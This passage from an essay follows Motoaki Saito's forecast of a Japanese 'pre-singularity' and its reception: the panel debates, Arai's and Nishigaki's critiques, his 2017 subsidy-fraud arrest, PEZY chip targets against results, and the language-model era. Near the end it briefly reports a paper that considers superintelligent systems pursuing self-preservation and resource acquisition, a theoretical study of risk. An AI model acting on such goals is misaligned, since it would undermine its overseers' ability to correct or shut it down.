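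Matsuda was more pessimistic than Saito about life afterwards. He drew on the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari's warning that most people might become economically and politically unnecessary. In the second part of the discussion, *What is the world's new common sense, "Singularity"? (Part 2)* (2017), Matsuda predicted that by 2045 people would probably stop dying of natural causes, and would then stay indoors for fear of being hit by a car. He worried that the rich would connect AI to their brains and reach an IQ of 1,000. Inoue's basic income would not close such a gap, so Matsuda suggested that the government offer every newborn a basic intelligence implant, much like a vaccination.

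The panel also discussed a call to ban general-purpose AI by a prominent Japanese researcher, whom Matsuda did not name. Matsuda thought the researcher was poorly informed, because the AI that people fear is the conscious kind. He added that the United States and China would carry on even if Japan stopped. His second point is an argument against a ban by Japan alone, but not against a worldwide agreement like the one Shumpei Kumon had proposed that year. The first point is weaker, because if an AI without consciousness can transform the world, it can presumably also do great damage.

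### Arai, Nishigaki and the limits of machines

Kazunori Saito reminded the panel that many AI researchers said the singularity would not happen. The best-known argument for this view came from Noriko Arai, the mathematician who had sat on the 2030 task force with Motoaki Saito, in a 2018 book on AI and children's reading. She argued that computers only calculate, and that mathematicians have found just three ways to make human thought calculable: logic, probability and statistics. In her view, none of these captures what a sentence means.

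If Arai was right, a faster computer would not help, because it would only do the same kind of calculation sooner. Saito had conceded this in his remark about the mouse brain. He was relying on greater complexity as well as speed, but Arai's objection also applies to complex calculations.

The optimists' best reply to Arai is a version of Matsuda's point about consciousness. A machine can do useful work with language whether or not it understands language as people do, and Saito's forecast depends only on machines doing that work. Later language models strongly support this reply. They learn statistically from huge amounts of text and now write working programs from instructions in ordinary language. People can still dispute whether these models understand meaning, but Arai's argument is no longer a reason to expect that machines will be unable to do jobs that depend on reading.

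Toru Nishigaki, an information scientist, argued from biology in his 2018 book *AI Genron*. Yamamoto summarizes the argument in a sympathetic review, *Nishigaki, Toru, AI Genron*. People decide the rules a machine follows, and an observer can in principle inspect them. A living thing changes its own rules as it adapts to its surroundings. It also changes how it changes them, which nobody outside can observe or fully predict. Nishigaki therefore called living things autonomous and machines heteronomous, meaning that their rules come from outside.

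Nishigaki applied this to learning and discovery. When a Google system learned to pick out cats in pictures, commentators said that it had acquired the concept of a cat. Nishigaki replied that it had only sorted images in a way that happened to match ours. Japanese supermarkets sell the same fish as *hamachi* if it is farmed and *buri* if it is wild, a distinction that is not based on how the fish looks. He also argued that a machine works out probabilities from past data, while a living thing has to cope with situations that have never occurred before. This challenges Saito, whose AI engine was to find new laws of nature by comparing patterns in existing data.

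Nishigaki also found a contradiction in Kurzweil. Kurzweil hoped to reach an intelligence beyond ours by copying the human brain, but the brain is imperfect, so a copy offers no route to perfect knowledge. This argument works against anyone who expects AI to reach absolute truth, but Saito's forecast requires only a machine that is much better than people at science, which the argument does not rule out.

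An optimist could reply to the main argument that a learning system also changes its own behaviour, in ways its makers often cannot predict. Nishigaki would answer that people still wrote the procedure by which it learns. Language models have left this disagreement largely unchanged. Some now work towards a goal for long stretches and choose their own steps, but people set the goal and designed the training, so by Nishigaki's definition they are still heteronomous. Yet they can do a great deal of work that once required a person, so the definition is a poor guide to what machines will be able to do.

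Nishigaki's warning about responsibility has held up better. He expected human and machine decisions to become so entangled that nobody could say who had made them, and feared that those who run AI systems would use this to escape blame. He thought a small group might present the output as an oracle that everyone else must believe, which he compared to religious rule. Saito was fairly relaxed about a future in which AI confirmed theories that most people could not follow. That comes close to Nishigaki's oracle, and Saito's loop has no step at which people who cannot follow the reasoning could challenge the result. Nishigaki wanted engineers to build tools that strengthen human intelligence instead.

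## Reception after Saito's arrest and in the years of generative AI, 2017 to 2026

In November 2017, Saito published his book with Inoue. That same month, Gyoukou, a supercomputer that ran on PEZY's new SC2 chip, came fourth on the Top500 list of the world's fastest machines. Prosecutors in Tokyo arrested Saito on 5 December.

### The criminal case

The prosecutors suspected Saito and a colleague, Daisuke Suzuki, of padding development costs to obtain 431 million yen in subsidies, as The Japan Times (2017) reported. The money came from the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), a state-backed body that funds industrial research.

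In July 2018 the Tokyo District Court sentenced Suzuki to three years in prison, suspended for four years. By then the case concerned about 653 million yen, which NEDO had paid in March and April 2014. The court concluded that Suzuki had colluded with Saito to submit a false report with inflated expenses. According to The Japan Times (2018), the judge accepted that Suzuki had not played a leading role and said that Saito had issued the instructions. Saito's own trial was still under way, so this was not a verdict on him. It is unclear how his trial ended or whether he appealed.

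The companies soon lost their largest computer, Gyoukou, which stood at the Yokohama institute of JAMSTEC, the state agency for marine and earth science. WikiChip Fuse's *Japan cancels contract, kicks out 4th fastest supercomputer amid fraud charges* reports that in April 2018 JAMSTEC ended its contract with ExaScaler, Saito's cooling company, and Gyoukou stopped running. ExaScaler had to remove the computer and put the previous system back.

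The case concerned claims for chip development costs, which NEDO had paid months before Saito published his forecast. It has no bearing on whether exascale computing could make energy free, but it was bound to affect how far people trusted him. Much of the forecast's early timetable rested on his own statements about what his companies would build, and outsiders had few ways to check them in advance.

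### Neglect more than rejection

Few if any commentators appear to have rejected the pre-singularity forecast because of the arrest, or to have publicly defended it. News coverage of the case treated Saito as a computer maker. *President of PEZY Computing Arrested, Charged with Fraud* (Feldman, 2017) described the company's chips, the machines that used them, and its capital. When The Japan Times explained in July 2018 why the company was noteworthy, it cited Gyoukou's ranking and did not mention the forecast.

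Technologists continued to judge the hardware separately from Saito. WikiChip Fuse called his three companies innovative and said their future was now at risk. *PEZY-SC4s* (Hatta, Tsunoda and colleagues, 2025), a presentation by PEZY engineers, reports that machines with the SC2 chip ranked first for energy efficiency in 2017 and 2018. Because that ranking was based on measured speed and electricity use, the machines could keep their reputation in a way that a forecast about 2030 could not.

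PEZY no longer presents its work as a route to the pre-singularity, at least to engineers. Hatta and colleagues traced the company's history from 2010 and listed its business as supercomputers, processors, cooling systems, and software for genome analysis and medical imaging, without mentioning Saito or his forecast. This is weak evidence that PEZY changed its view, because Saito had also left the forecast out when he spoke to specialists in 2015.

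The arrest probably contributed to the silence, but it may not be the only reason. The public had learned of the forecast mostly from Saito's own books, talks and interviews, and no group of researchers had taken it up. If editors and officials stopped inviting him, the idea would have faded without anyone changing their mind about it. The term "pre-singularity" survived in explainers such as the one on IoTBiz.

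### Chips that fell short, and one measure that held up

Saito's hardware targets are the easiest part of the forecast to check. In March 2017 he said that 100 petaflops was technically possible that year. Gyoukou reached 19.4 petaflops by November, about a fifth of that. This was still a remarkable result for a small company whose Shoubu had only just passed one petaflops in June 2016, but it left Saito well behind schedule before his arrest. To reach an exaflops in 2018, he would have needed a machine about fifty times faster than Gyoukou within a year, so the criminal case alone cannot explain why he missed that date.

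The chip plans slipped in the same way, over a longer period. The table compares the plans in Saito's 2017 slides with the figures Hatta and colleagues gave eight years later. Speeds are in teraflops (trillion operations per second) at double precision, the standard for scientific work. Memory bandwidth, in terabytes per second, is the rate at which a chip can exchange data with its memory.

| Chip | Cores | Speed | Memory bandwidth |
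|---|---|---|---|
| SC2, in the 2017 slides | 2,048 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| SC2, as built | 2,048 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| SC3, planned | 8,096 | 21.8 | 12.2 |
| SC3, released in 2020 | 4,096 | 19.7 | 1.2 |
| SC4, planned for 2020 | 16,192 | 52.5 | 24.4 |
| SC4s, due in 2026 | 2,048 | 24.6 | 3.3 |

The core counts make the shortfall look worse than it was. The SC3 had half the planned cores but 90 percent of the planned speed, because each core did more work. The SC4s falls further short, with less than half the speed Saito had planned for the SC4, and it comes about six years later. The comparison may be slightly unfair, since PEZY had earlier used the letter "s" for a cut-down version of the SC3, but the company presented the SC4s as its fourth generation.

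The chips fell furthest short of Saito's plans in memory bandwidth. The SC2's bandwidth was about a twentieth of the figure in his slides, which suggests it shipped without the wirelessly linked stacked memory he had planned. The SC3 reached a tenth of its target. A program has to perform about 130 operations for every double-precision number it fetches to keep the SC3 fully busy, whereas the planned chip would have needed only about 14. Many scientific simulations cannot reuse their data that much, so the chip would spend part of its time waiting. PEZY used HBM3, a standard type of stacked memory, for the SC4s.

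Saito did much better on energy efficiency, the measure that had made him well known. He planned 54.5 gigaflops per watt for the SC3, and Hatta and colleagues reported 51.6 when the chip multiplies large tables of numbers. He planned 82 for the SC4, and the engineers estimated 115 for the SC4s from a simulation that counted only the power used by the cores. The whole chip will be less efficient than that, but Saito was broadly right to expect that small companies could keep cutting the electricity needed for each calculation.

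Saito was much too optimistic about how powerful the systems would be. In the 2017 slides, a single tower of SC4 chips would deliver 100 petaflops in 2020. The system that PEZY planned in 2025 has 90 computers with four SC4s chips each and a peak of 8.6 petaflops. That is less than half the speed of Gyoukou and under one percent of an exaflops.

### Exascale arrived elsewhere

Japan's state project also missed exascale by the usual measure. Before the launch of Fugaku, the successor to the K computer, The Next Platform expected it to peak at about 400 petaflops at double precision. Fugaku recorded 442 petaflops in the Top500 speed test in November 2020. In May 2022 the American machine Frontier became the first on the list to pass one exaflops, reaching 1.1. Saito's date was therefore about four years early, and the original date in his book, 2020, about two.

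Electricity limited Fugaku's peak speed. Its designers had 30 to 40 megawatts, and The Next Platform estimated that an exaflops machine with similar processors would need 60 to 80. Satoshi Matsuoka, who directs the RIKEN centre responsible for Fugaku, said the plan had always been to run real applications up to a hundred times faster than K, whatever the peak speed. His team invested heavily in memory bandwidth and raised it to 29 times K's. Saito had also seen the need for more memory bandwidth, but he failed to deliver the memory.

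Saito's date for exascale computing looks more accurate if low-precision operations count. Physical simulations usually need double precision, which stores each number in 64 bits. Neural networks can often work with 16 bits, and a chip can process these shorter numbers much faster. In 2018 researchers used the American supercomputer Summit to train a neural network to recognise extreme weather, and reached a peak of 1.13 billion billion low-precision operations per second. By that measure, exascale computing arrived in the year Saito had named. But Saito intended his computer mainly for simulation, and he had compared it with K and its successor, whose speeds were measured in double precision. Summit's result is closer to his plan for a faster AI engine.

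Saito did recognise what such an engine would require. In 2017 he listed large, fast memory and variable-precision calculation among the goals of his company Deep Insights, and both became central to AI chips. It is unclear whether Deep Insights ever finished its engine, and other companies built the chips that the generative AI boom depended on. PEZY's engineers have since adapted the SC3 to run language models such as Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3.

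### Whether the pre-singularity came in 2025

The pre-singularity, as Saito described it, has not arrived as of December 2026. People in Japan still pay for electricity, most working-age adults still need a job, and everyone still grows old. None of the three changes that his publisher put at the centre of the 2015 book has happened, even in part of the country.

Saito had made the 2025 date depend on the understanding of the public and the government, and he could say that they never reached it. That would excuse the missed date but make the forecast very hard to test, because nobody can say how much understanding would have been enough. His claim that 2016 was already the first year of the pre-singularity is also hard to test, because a transformation that has begun without any visible change in energy, work or ageing could have begun in almost any year.

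The time Saito earlier predicted between exascale computing and the pre-singularity is a better test of his forecast. His book allowed ten years, and in 2016 he allowed five. Counting from Frontier, which reached exascale in 2022, those periods end in 2032 and 2027. The ten-year forecast could still come true, as could his original date of about 2030. The five-year forecast looks close to failing, since a year is very little time to build enough power stations to make energy free.

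Medicine has progressed, but much less than Saito forecast. Faster genome analysis, for example, helps researchers and doctors but is far from stopping ageing. Hatta and colleagues reported that four SC3 chips can run a standard genome analysis in 33 minutes per sample, while eight of Nvidia's H100 chips take 37, so the SC3 is more than twice as fast per chip. Genome analysis is in one of the fields where Saito expected supercomputers to matter most.

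A speaker lecturing at Japan's finance ministry in 2025 said that AI researchers had nearly always expected advances later than they came. Saito's dates for hardware and society were too early. They could err in opposite directions because the researchers were predicting what software would learn to do, and a breakthrough in training can spread within months, while Saito's dates also depended on chip factories, power supplies and eventually legislation. He predicted the singularity itself for 2030, which has not yet come.

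### The loop of hypothesis and simulation after ten years

Saito's ideas about science look stronger than his ideas about society. In mathematics, AI systems now run something close to his loop. They have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, and proof-checking software can confirm every step. A wrong attempt wastes little time or computing power, so a system can make a great many of them, which is the advantage Saito saw in automatic testing.

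Mathematics is the easiest case for such a loop, because a proof is correct if each step follows from the last, and checking this requires no experiment. It does not require an exascale machine either, so the computing power that Saito's supercomputers were meant to supply turned out not to matter here. In physics and biology, someone still has to make a new material or drug and test it. Saito was right that machines would come to reason beyond most people's ability to follow, but he overestimated how much they could settle by simulation alone.

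Japan's "AI for Science" policy also pairs AI with simulation, which resembles Saito's loop but is not evidence that he influenced the policy. Koichi Takahashi of RIKEN was promoting AI-driven science in the same year that Saito described his loop, and Takahashi worked inside the research system that the policy serves. A government that owned a large supercomputer and wanted to use AI might well have combined the two without either man's influence.

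Planners of the next national supercomputer have also come to share one of Saito's premises, that progress now depends on new designs. Matsuoka told The Next Platform that RIKEN wanted a successor about 20 times more powerful than Fugaku, tentatively in 2028, and that existing technology could not practically be scaled up to that performance. The designers would need new architectures, without help from Moore's law. When Saito made this argument in 2017, it was already a common view among chip engineers.

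### A debate about language models

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Japanese discussion of the singularity turned to language models. Hitachi published a conversation with the Kyoto University philosopher Yasuo Deguchi, titled *The Singularity Is Already Here*, about generative AI and the well-being of people at work. According to the introduction, people say ChatGPT and similar systems have suddenly brought the singularity closer. Like Saito's "social singularity", the conversation is about how people will live, but the cause is a program that anyone can use through a website, and free energy is not involved.

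Ryunosuke Ishizaki and Mahito Sugiyama (2024), of the National Institute of Informatics, where Noriko Arai also works, examined the stricter meaning of "singularity" by asking whether a language model could increase its own intelligence independently and exponentially. They started from the philosopher David Chalmers's conditions for a singularity. One condition is that the method used to make intelligent systems can be extended to make better ones. They then looked at programs that already do something similar by scoring their own answers and learning from the scores, improving the code used to improve other code, or finding and fixing their own errors.

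Ishizaki and Sugiyama also considered what goals a superintelligent system might have. They drew on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of goals that would be useful to almost any such system, including self-preservation and acquiring resources. They aimed to assess the danger in theory, and they thought a safe intelligence explosion could bring enormous benefits. The important step in their work is a system improving its own software. Saito also expected machines to help design their successors, but he was thinking of supercomputers, and each new generation takes years to build.

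Inoue has kept his argument about the economy, and in his 2026 slides for the communications ministry he again set out his growth model and the forecast from his 2016 book. Generative AI has given mixed support to his predictions about jobs. He expected software to affect office work well before robots could replace drivers and carers, and language models do threaten clerical tasks more than physical ones. But he also expected creative work to be among the last to go, and programs that write and draw were among the first generative systems to reach the public. This probably strengthens his case for a basic income, since people who lose office jobs now seem less likely to be able to turn to creative work.

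Matsuo has gained the most influence over policy. He chairs the government's panel of AI experts, while Saito's known role advising the government on AI was his seat on the 2030 task force. The appointment shows that officials trust Matsuo's judgement, but not all of his 2015 predictions came true. He had expected Japan's opportunity to lie in robots that see and learn to move. The boom that followed came mainly from systems trained on vast amounts of text, and American companies led it, as he had feared they would wherever AI depended on large amounts of data. His advice to concentrate on factories, farms and building sites may still prove sound, because physical work there remains harder to automate than writing.

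Recent mentions of Saito are few. One is a March 2024 post on the blogging site note.com about his plan to combine AGI with a basic income. If the post describes the plan correctly, Saito had moved closer to Inoue's views. No ministry, political party or well-known economist appears to have taken up the plan, and one blog post is too little evidence to judge how large a following he still has.
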